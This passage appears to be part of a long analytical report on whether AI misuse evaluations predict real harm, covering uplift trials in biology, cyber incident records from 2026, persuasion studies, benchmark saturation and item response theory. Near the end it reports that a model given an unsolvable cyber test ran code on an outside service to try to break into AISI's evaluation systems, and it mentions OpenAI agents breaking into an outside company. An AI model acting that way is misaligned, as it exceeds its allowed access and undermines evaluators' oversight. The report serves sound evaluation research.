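By a rough estimate, better advice could have doubled the number of people who completed the task. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed it, or 32%, compared with 18.4% in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, better advice could soon make the effect larger than the small one found in the trial.

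A more specific test would have given some warning of this weakness. In AISI's own evaluations of models from the same period, agents could retrieve DNA sequences from databases but struggled to put together a complete design. That result was a better guide to performance on the DNA task than the models' high virology scores.

### AISI's trial of written protocols

AISI found a much larger effect when people only had to write a laboratory protocol. For viral recovery, which means producing a virus from its genetic material, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people who used only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

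Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which isn't the same thing. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the increase in the success rate depends on where it starts. AISI didn't publish the starting rate. Here is what 4.7 times the odds would mean for three possible values:

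| Feasible with the internet alone | Feasible with a model | Increase in the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0-fold |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7-fold |
| 60% | 88% | 1.5-fold |

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4-fold.

Transformer also wrote that AISI tested the capability in a real laboratory, but AISI's claim is narrower. AISI used the rubric from its Long-Form Tasks to score protocols written by models, then tried selected ones in a laboratory to check the scores. It doesn't give the number of protocols or how many worked, and it doesn't claim that novices carried them out. Trying a few promising protocols can show that some high-scoring protocols work, but not how often low-scoring ones would.

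AISI's question sets show models even further ahead. The baselines come from people with doctorates or similar professional experience:

| AISI test | Expert score | Best models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | About 60% higher than experts |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost 90% higher than experts |
| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above experts since mid-2025 |

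These differences are relative, so a score "60% higher" than 38% is about 61% of full marks. In chemistry, where the experts scored 48% on the general questions, AISI described models as quickly catching up with the models' own lead in biology.

The protocol result and the laboratory trial can both be right, because a novice needs more than a good plan. Suppose 60% of novices would eventually find a workable plan online, as eight weeks of searching could well allow. If a model multiplied the odds of having one by 4.7, 88% would have one. If the laboratory work then succeeded equally often in both groups, overall success would rise 1.5-fold, close to the laboratory trial's pooled estimate of 1.42.

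If only 5% would find a plan without a model, the same calculation gives a fourfold rise, well above the pooled estimate's upper limit of 2.62. The two results would be much harder to reconcile, unless models also made the later work less successful or the tasks differed in some other important way. AISI could largely settle this by publishing both groups' success rates.

AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers and doesn't compare these novices with a group that had no model. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Even a clear link wouldn't prove that the model caused the success, since people who get further in an experiment have more to ask about.

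### What other trials have found

The other public trials mostly follow the same pattern, with larger gains on paper than in practice.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | Planning a biological threat | GPT-4 (2023) | Gains of 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic | Novices | Written plans | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2.5 times the control group's score |
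| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer-based biology | Several, mid-2025 | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer |
| AISI | Non-experts | Written viral recovery protocol | Not named, 2025 or earlier | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| Anthropic | Biologists with doctorates | Written plan for reconstructing a virus | Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 1.97 times the control group's score |
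| Anthropic | 33 biologists with doctorates | Written plans | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.64 of full marks against 0.37 |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 novices | Making bacteria produce a small protein, in a laboratory | A reasoning model, 2025 or earlier | Not significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Five laboratory tasks | Several, mid-2025 | 1.42-fold on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |
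| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people of varied skill | Simulated cyberattacks | Several, mid-2025 | Mostly not significant |

The effects in the last column aren't comparable, since doubling a score doesn't necessarily mean twice as many workable plans. In Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, models raised the biologists' scores significantly, but graders didn't consider any of the plans fully viable.

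Neither laboratory trial tested experts. METR points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when the work is new. This is a serious gap, because people with laboratory experience can spot bad advice and need less help to become dangerous.

The cyber trial's detailed results resemble those of the laboratory trial. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Models helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because it got people started and perhaps motivated them to continue. With AI, novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither speed-up was statistically significant.

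However, these results are probably a poor guide to cyberattacks today. The trial ended in January 2026, and by the end of that year, models could complete AISI's hardest simulated network without human help. A user who only has to set the goal can't limit the model's performance by asking poor questions, whereas in biology somebody still has to do the physical work.

### How many people a trial needs

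The low success rate in the laboratory is a statistical problem as well as a finding. To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, a trial needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people in each group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 5% to 10%, this is

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

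so the whole trial would need about 860 people. A doubling is much easier to detect when success is common:

| Success rate without the model | With the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which would have required about 75 people per group. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, which made the trial too small. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 a person, so 860 people would cost nearly $11 million at the same rate. METR says most of the costs are fixed, so the real figure would be lower.

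The trial did establish how often novices succeed without AI, which METR says experts had disagreed about, so researchers can now plan new trials around the right starting rate. To detect a rise of 15 percentage points, METR's example of a larger effect, a new trial would need about 80 people per group. A trial of that size is practical, but it would still miss a doubling from 5% to 10% most of the time.

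Even for an easier outcome such as growing cells, detecting the gap between 55.3% and 68.8% would take about 200 people per group. Trials could instead test each person both with and without a model, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their participants, so that differences in ability between people largely cancel out. This works for separate questions but poorly for laboratory skills, because people retain techniques they learn in the first half of the trial.

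### Why predictive validity remains unproven

To show that a benchmark predicts uplift, researchers would need to measure uplift for several models with different scores and check whether it rises with the score. Existing trials aren't set up for this. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely among models; OpenAI's models generated 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. The trial therefore produced one uplift estimate for the whole mixture, which can't show whether o3, with its high virology score, helped participants more than the other models did.

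Combining trials doesn't solve the problem. With five pairs of scores and uplift results, a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, and each uplift result is very uncertain. The trials also differ in their tasks, participants and control groups. If one trial finds a larger effect than another, its model may be better, or its task may be easier to do with a model.

The models are also out of date by the time researchers publish. Hong and colleagues' results came out six months after the trial ended, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored well above o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test. Any formula fitted to the trial would have to extrapolate to scores higher than those of any model the participants used.

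METR has suggested a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models come out. This would provide results for more models on the same tasks, which a test of predictive validity needs. It would also make it harder to recruit enough people, because each model needs its own group. Randomly assigning people to an old or a new model, as in METR's pilot, would remove the need for a group without AI each time. But the difference between two models is usually smaller than the difference between a model and no AI, so each comparison might need more people.

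### Written plans as early warning

Evaluators who can't wait for a trial must decide how much weight to give a model's written plans. The case for treating them as an early warning is that an attacker usually needs a workable plan first, so models should improve at planning before novices improve in the laboratory. The timing fits, since AISI saw the first feasible protocols in late 2024 and the laboratory trial showed signs of a modest benefit the following summer. If bad advice held those novices back, as the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests, better plans should lead to better results. A false alarm also usually does less harm than a missed danger.

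Plan scores have so far overstated practical help. Amazon's study found expert-level instruction in all four of its domains but a material gain in only one. The gap also affects trained researchers doing legitimate work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. A correct plan can also leave out what a novice most needs, such as what healthy cells look like.

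Both arguments are sound, and they support different uses of the score. As with multiple-choice tests, a low score is reassuring. A high score is a reason to run a trial and prepare safeguards, but it shouldn't be used as a measure of uplift. A high score also becomes less useful as a warning over time. Leading models have been able to write feasible protocols for two years, so passing this test no longer shows when practical help is about to become dangerous.

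Evaluators could get a better warning from the records of past trials. They can give each new model the questions that novices asked, including the badly worded ones, and check its advice against what is now known to work. This is easy to automate for steps with a definite answer, such as which materials to use, and it tests the model on the points where people failed. It would still miss part of the effect, because a novice who gets a better first answer will ask different questions afterward.

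## Testing the metric against recorded attacks and field experiments

Records of real attacks might show whether criminals use a model and how much damage they do with it, which human trials can't show because they take place under controlled conditions. Cybercrime offers the best chance of checking a score against such records, because attacks are common and several organisations count them.

### What incident data would have to show

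A rise in attacks can validate a score only if someone used the score to predict the rise beforehand. The prediction needs a quantity, a date and a probability, or almost any outcome will seem to fit. "AI will make attacks more common" is too vague. A useful forecast would be that if a freely available model completes a particular simulated network attack in half of its attempts, there is a 70% chance that ransomware cases will rise by at least 30% within a year.

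The count also has to mean the same thing throughout. The number of breach reports depends on several things at once:

reports = attempted attacks × share that succeed × organisations affected per success × share that report it

If attempts only double but each successful attack affects two and a half times as many organisations, reports rise fivefold. A stricter reporting law could raise the number of reports without any extra attacks.

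Even with a stable count, evaluators have to separate AI from other causes, such as a new criminal group or a serious flaw in popular software. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre proposed that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI, but all of these changes could have other causes. A better approach is to compare attacks that AI is expected to help with to similar attacks that it isn't. If the first kind grows by 60% and the second by 10%, AI may account for about 50 percentage points of the first kind's growth, provided both would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

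### The 2025 case against cyber scores

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that evaluators can learn little about risk from a capability score unless they also consider whether attackers would adopt the capability and how much harm they could do with it.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT, which can write fluent emails, had come out in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a nonprofit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. If losing free domains had such a large effect, writing emails was probably not what limited the attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite an argument that scammers may not want fluent emails, because obvious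 scams save effort by drawing replies from only the most gullible people.

The researchers also ran their own test, using 100 technical questions an attacker might ask a chatbot. Each question had a neutral version and a version that revealed the malicious purpose.

| Model | Helped, neutral version | Helped, purpose revealed | Correct, neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 64% | 55% |
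| GPT-4 | 99% | 68% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 81% | 33% |

Despite these results, they rated the risk moderate. A chatbot that answers such questions speeds up known techniques for people who already have some skill, but it doesn't let a novice carry out a whole attack or let anyone attack on a much larger scale.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda are right that a score alone can't establish risk. But their "moderate" rating is no better validated than the scores they criticise, since it rests on their own judgement and makes no prediction that could turn out wrong. They accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology. They also discuss the objection that broad capability testing gives early warning, because nobody can reliably say in advance which capabilities will become threats. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow.

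### The record of autumn 2026

In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said attackers were using agent software originally built for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents worked faster and more exhaustively than people, but they exploited no new weaknesses and were easy to detect.

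This is the most direct evidence that AI has increased attacks, because the agency identified the tools involved, but Martin's article gives no count to compare with a forecast. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had written in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found flaws. Both accounts could be true if attackers mostly used old flaws, but they also suggest that attacks can rise for weeks before the public record shows it.

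The figures below come from *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), in which Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, summarises data breaches caused by unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
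| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate of reports rose fivefold from September to October, but the number of attacks may not have, because one attack can produce several reports. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same breach, and an attack on a shared service can produce far more reports. According to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), an attack on one Japanese information service on 13 November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that single attack would add more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. A private survey in the same article found only 237 breach cases in all of November, so it can't have counted each affected company separately.

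The figures are also preliminary, and the regulator had never released preliminary figures before, as Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) points out. They leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true scale could be larger, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Attacks still seem likely to have increased, since reports had been rising every month since May. AI's role is much less certain. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office has described the use of AI to research targets and break in only as a possibility, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026).

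The number of recorded software vulnerabilities is a poor measure of attacks. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities for 2026 by 13 November and that another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. Many of them are defenders, and a flaw they find and fix may never harm anyone. Attackers had exploited one of the 1,415 vulnerabilities covered by Microsoft's October release, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

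VulnCheck also found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. At that rate, the number exploited would have doubled along with the total, from about 670 of the 2025 vulnerabilities to 1,400 of those recorded so far in 2026. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's analysts likewise found that exploitation had grown by almost 100%. But additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose by only 37% while published flaws rose by 105%, which would mean that the exploited share fell by a third. The sources probably differ in how much evidence they require before they call a flaw exploited.

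These figures don't measure the number of attacks, because criminals can use one flaw against thousands of organisations. They also exclude much of what the NCSC described. A break-in that uses a forgotten password or an exposed access key doesn't change any of the vulnerability statistics, because neither is a new software flaw.

Counts of published attack code are unreliable too. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed over 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, close to their total for all of 2025. Peterson (2026) says in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits are now common and that the researchers' most common reason for rejecting a submission is that it contains no exploit code.

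### Which scores gave a warning

None of the cyber scores covered so far came with a dated forecast of how many attacks would follow, so the scores can be matched to the autumn's events only in hindsight.

The best forecast came from the NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, rather than from a test. The agency judged it almost certain that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. It expected attackers to improve existing techniques instead of inventing new ones, and most groups to rely on commercial and open models. These predictions fit the autumn record, but they drew on classified intelligence and expert judgement, so their success doesn't validate any score. The agency also considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. The OpenAI agents that broke into an outside company in July 2026 arguably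 proved that wrong, although no criminal was directing them.

In Google DeepMind's 2025 tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges but only 1 of the 12 hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI would mainly make attackers faster and let them work at a larger scale, which is close to what the NCSC later described. However, the score did not indicate when this change would come. Rodriguez and colleagues also proposed tracking the cost of a fixed set of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods. Such an index might have given a clearer warning, since falling cost was a large part of the change.

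AISI found that open models trailed the leading ones by about four months in cyber performance, and this lag best fits the timing of the rise in attacks. A model first completed AISI's simulated company network in April 2026, so open models would be expected to do the same around August. The NCSC dates the rise in attacks from September. This may be a coincidence, and one match found after the fact is very weak evidence, but evaluators could use the same reasoning to make a forecast next time.

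The human trial with 157 participants gave little warning of the autumn attacks, partly because it tested people who were asking a model for help, whereas the attackers let agents do much of the work. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's moderate rating has the same limitation. But they warned that the risk would rise considerably if someone released open tools that automated part of an attack, so their paper is a better guide to the autumn attacks than its main conclusion suggests.

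### Access, attackers and defences

The strongest model's score is a poor guide to current attacks if criminals can't use that model. The NCSC found criminals using cheap open models and resold access, so when a capability reaches open models may matter more than when a leading developer first achieves it.

Attackers must also have a reason to switch. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four: lower costs, larger scale, less need for skill and better evasion of defences. The tools of autumn 2026 offered the first two and probably the third, but did not help attackers evade defences. They were popular anyway, which suggests that an attacker with enough targets can tolerate being caught often. The attacks also did not need to be new to cause harm, although Lukošiūtė and Swanda treat novelty as one sign of a serious threat.

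Defences make a large difference as well. Suppose criminals try 100,000 organisations, 2% of which have exposed an access key, and find 5% of those keys. They get into 100 organisations. With an agent that finds 20% of the keys, they get into 400. If the agent is also cheap enough for them to try five times as many organisations, the number rises to 2,000. If defenders then halve the share of organisations with exposed keys, it falls to 1,000. A capability test would measure only the improvement from 5% to 20%.

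Evaluators could measure attack volume more directly with decoy servers, which have no legitimate users and record everyone who tries to break in. Counts from a fixed set of decoys don't depend on how often victims report attacks, and current attack agents are noisy enough to recognise. Whenever a capable open model comes out, an evaluator could publish a forecast of attack volume and compare it with the decoys' records a few months later. The counts would become less reliable if attackers made their agents stealthier.

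### Catastrophes are too rare to count

This approach fails for biological catastrophes, because there are almost no events to count. If catastrophes happen independently at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). The highest rate that is still compatible with a quiet period, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

r = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

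After five years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months, so this record excludes almost no estimate that anyone seriously holds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated a yearly epidemic risk of 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI. The chance of five years without an epidemic is 98.5% at the lower rate and 92.7% at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after five such years, give the lower one a probability of only about 51.5%. Bringing the upper bound on the yearly risk down to 1.5% would take 200 years without an epidemic, and AI models would be very different long before then.

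Biological attacks are too rare for incident counts to validate a biological metric, and a lack of attacks isn't evidence that a high score was a false alarm. Evaluators can count more frequent warning signs, such as suspicious orders for DNA, but those counts depend on how closely suppliers check orders. Evaluators would also have to estimate how often a suspicious order leads to an attack.

### Measuring persuasion directly

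Manipulation is much easier to study because researchers can safely measure the outcome itself. They can randomly assign people to talk to a model or to a human persuader, then see what they do or believe. Unlike incident counts, the results don't depend on victims reporting what happened.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from AISI and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is especially useful because people gave up their own money rather than just reporting a change of opinion on a questionnaire. It is also closer to fraud than AISI's study of fraud prompts, which graded model outputs and involved no victims. But a scammer, unlike a charity fundraiser, has to avoid suspicion and often has to keep up the deception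 for weeks.

A second experiment shows how much the setting matters. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

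An evaluator who predicted the covert campaign's effect from the open conversation alone would have overestimated it 21-fold. Secrecy may not explain the whole gap, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, and some users may have heard far less of the argument.

The method with the larger effect on each person also isn't necessarily the larger threat, because it may reach fewer people. If only 5% of an audience agreed to an openly persuasive conversation that moved them by 21 points, average opinion across the whole audience would move by about 1 point, the same as in the covert campaign. But the covert campaign requires control of a chatbot that people already use for other things. A company that runs a popular chatbot has that control, while a small propaganda group usually doesn't and would have to attract people to an open conversation. A test of persuasion should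 therefore copy how an attacker reaches people as well as the arguments the attacker uses.

These experiments could also provide the evidence that laboratory trials lack. Researchers could score several models with a cheap automated persuasion test, publish a forecast of how much money each would raise, and then randomly assign people to the models. Running the experiment with both open and covert persuasion would show whether a score that predicts results in one setting also predicts them in the other.

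## Keeping the metric informative as models improve

Checking a score against real outcomes can take months, and by then the newest models may all score near the top of the test. Even a validated metric doesn't help with a release decision if every new model gets the same score. Evaluators therefore need to know how soon their tests will stop distinguishing between models, and how to replace those tests so that new models can still be compared with older ones.

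### How quickly tests saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the leading models and are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the leading models cluster at a low score, they call this stagnation, and it may end when a better kind of model arrives.

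They measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). The share rose from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. The sample may understate the effect of age because Akhtar and colleagues chose benchmarks that people still used, which made it unlikely to include tests that everyone had abandoned after they saturated.

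The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on how the standard error is calculated. It uses the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, to stop huge benchmarks from dominating. If the top five models scored between 86% and 90%, the index would be 0.93 for a benchmark of 100 questions and 0.47 for one of 10,000, even though a four-point gap on 10,000 questions is unmistakable by ordinary statistical standards. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, but the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate than about how many do.

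Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Larger benchmarks were too, though this is partly an artifact of the measure, since more questions shrink the standard error. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no detectable difference. Neither did hiding the test data, but only four benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. Still, misuse evaluators shouldn't expect secrecy to keep a test useful for long, because a model can get better at a skill without seeing the questions.

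Public cyber tests became uninformative especially fast. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that agents built by the security company Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by the end of 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin had given its agents extra training and human expertise, so an ordinary user might not have matched their results, but a well-funded criminal group could.

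A saturated test can also make a dangerous model look ordinary. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum scores. This helped hide how much better the April version of Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

### How long a new test lasts

METR's doubling time of 3.6 months allows a rough estimate of how long a new set of tasks will be useful. If the hardest task is h times as long as current models can handle, models double their task length every d months, and the set takes b months to build, then

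months of use = d × log₂(h) − b

For example, if the longest task in a set is eight times the current time horizon, models need three doublings, or 10.8 months, to reach it. If the tasks take six months to build, just under five months of use remain. The set still has some value after that, because a model whose time horizon has just reached the longest task would fail it half the time.

For an evaluation to stay useful for a full year, its hardest task would have to be 32 times as long as the current level. Public models are now at up to 27 hours, so the task would take a skilled person 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Building the evaluation faster is a better option, because cutting the building time from six months to two adds four months of use, while doubling the length of the hardest task adds only 3.6.

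AISI's slower estimate for cyber tasks, a doubling every eight months, would give the same set 18 months of use instead of five. Both figures assume that longer tasks are steadily harder for models, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this was not true of tasks under half an hour. If tasks between 27 and 216 hours turned out to be about equally hard, a single model release could exhaust the set.

Harder tests can be expensive as well as slow to build. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cyber test, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Twenty of them, the number in ExploitBench, would cost $1 million to $2 million. A responsible evaluator would also have to tell the software's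 makers about the flaws, and once they published their fixes, future models could learn the answers.

### Putting old and new tests on one scale

When evaluators replace a test, they can't directly compare 40% on the new one with 90% on the old one. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gets round this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the models together. Jin and colleagues used it for the knowledge scores in FUSE. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

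P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape but uses human working time in place of estimated difficulty.

The formula also shows why saturated tests are uninformative. The information that a question provides about a model's ability is

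I = a² × P × (1 − P)

With a = 2, a question the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 1 unit of information, while one it has a 98% chance of answering correctly provides 0.08. A hundred of the easier questions therefore provide about as much information as eight of the harder ones.

Evaluators can shorten a test by always giving the model the question that is most informative at its estimated ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight benchmarks of refusal and truthfulness, with answers from up to 192 models. On three of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen this way estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones, at 1–3% of the cost of the full test. But with 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

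The method is therefore most useful where each item is expensive, such as an agent task that costs hundreds of dollars to run, but those tests have also been run on the fewest models. Even with their large group of models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the estimates unstable without statistical adjustments. When they fitted one benchmark, AdvBench, separately on two halves of the group, the 25 questions that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. The adjustments raised this to 68%. Estimates from a misuse test run on only a dozen models would need even more caution.

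To put an old test and a new one on the same scale, evaluators include some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both. Suppose the software sets the average ability of each group of models to zero. In spring, it estimates the anchors' average difficulty at 0.4. In autumn, a stronger group takes the new test, and the same anchors come out at −1.1. The questions haven't changed, so an ability of 0 on the autumn scale equals 1.5 on the spring scale. Adding 1.5 to every autumn ability assumes that a unit is the same size on both scales. If it isn't, evaluators also have to rescale.

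Models can also serve as anchors if the same ones are run on both tests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses shared models to put 40 sets of benchmark results from 2024 to 2026 on one scale. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has results in 17 of those sets, spanning the whole period. When a benchmark saturates, the method automatically gives it less weight at the top of the scale.

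### When no anchor separates the new models

Anchors stop working when every new model gets all of them right. Suppose a test has ten anchors with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. A model with an ability of 3 would get all ten right 83% of the time, and a model with an ability of 5 would do so 99.7% of the time. A perfect score therefore shows that a model's ability is well above the anchors' difficulty, but hardly shows how far above. The evaluator can still rank the new models on the new test, but can't say how much better they are than the old models.

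Running old models on the new test helps only if they solve some of it. If they fail everything, the result shows only that even the easiest tasks are too hard for them. Evaluators therefore need to add tasks of intermediate difficulty before the old test saturates, even though these seem a waste of money because they are too hard for the old models and too easy for the newest ones.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices, sensibly requires that any anchor benchmark connecting two periods have enough models tested on it on each side of the boundary, and that scores still vary after the boundary. Even a benchmark that meets these conditions may work poorly if the models are too similar. On a set of chess puzzles, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.21 with estimated capability across 20 models in a narrow range of ability. This may be partly because chess skill is unusual,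 but any test looks worse when the models differ little.

Anchors can also leak into new models' training data. They then become easier for those models alone, and the link makes every new model look more capable than it is. Evaluators can check whether a few anchors have become much easier than the rest and drop those few.

Old models can also become unavailable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had to leave one model out of their results in *Humanity's First Exam* because Google had withdrawn it and was redirecting requests to its successor. Evaluators should keep several open models among their anchors, since developers can't withdraw a model that evaluators have already downloaded.

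### Having a model write harder tasks

Because building time matters so much, it is tempting to have a model write the new tasks. The Tokyo company Sakana AI developed one such system to breed new models, not to test for misuse, but the method would be similar. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, describe how it works:

1. A large model gets an existing task and, depending on how many of the current models solve it, writes a harder, easier or different version. Each new task comes with an answer and a program that scores attempts.
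2. A second model compares the draft with the three most similar existing tasks and rejects it if it adds little.
3. The model that wrote the task tries to solve it. The system runs the scoring program on the attempt and has the model fix any errors.
4. The current models try the task. If none of them can solve it, the system discards it and goes back to the original.

The last step, discarding unsolved tasks, is a serious problem for a misuse metric because it removes the very hard tasks that would keep the metric useful. The system can't distinguish these from impossible tasks, so it discards both. Evaluators could save the unsolved tasks and try them on the next model. If that model solves one, the task was valid, but by then a model already has the ability that the task was meant to detect.

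Impossible tasks can also be risky to run. UK AISI once accidentally gave a model a cyber test that had no solution, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It did no damage, but a generator that produces thousands of tasks will produce many that can't be solved.

A generator can write tasks beyond its own ability when creating a problem is easier than solving it. For example, it can plant a flaw at a known location in a large program, and the tested model then has to find it. It can also chain together tasks that it can solve individually. If it solves each of 20 steps 90% of the time, it would complete the whole chain only 12% of the time, but it can prepare and check each step separately. Such a chain mainly tests endurance, which is much of what makes a cyber range hard, so the approach suits cyber tests fairly well.

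Using a model to generate test problems works badly when writing the answer depends on knowledge the model may lack. A model can't reliably write the correct solution to a laboratory problem beyond its abilities, and its scoring program only checks whether an attempt matches that solution, which may be wrong. Someone needs to supply outside information, such as unpublished experimental results. Axios reports that when EquiStamp brought up the cost of unpublished flaws, one AI company replied that its model could find new ones. This would save money, but a test built from flaws that today's model found can't measure how many it missed, and that model would already have the answers.

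Experts therefore still have to validate the tasks. If it takes an expert c hours to check a draft and a share q of the drafts are usable, then

expert hours per usable task = c / q

Kelly and colleagues provide a value for q. They wrote elementary questions in groups of similar ones, and an audit removed 115 of the 251 groups for faults such as ambiguous wording or wrong answers, leaving 54%. At that rate, if each draft takes an hour to check, an evaluator would need 1.9 expert hours per usable task. If an expert takes four hours to write a task from scratch, the generator cuts the work by more than half. But if harder tasks take two hours to check and only 30% pass, each usable task takes 6.7 hours, and it would be quicker for the expert to write them. So generation is likely to save the least time on the hardest tasks.

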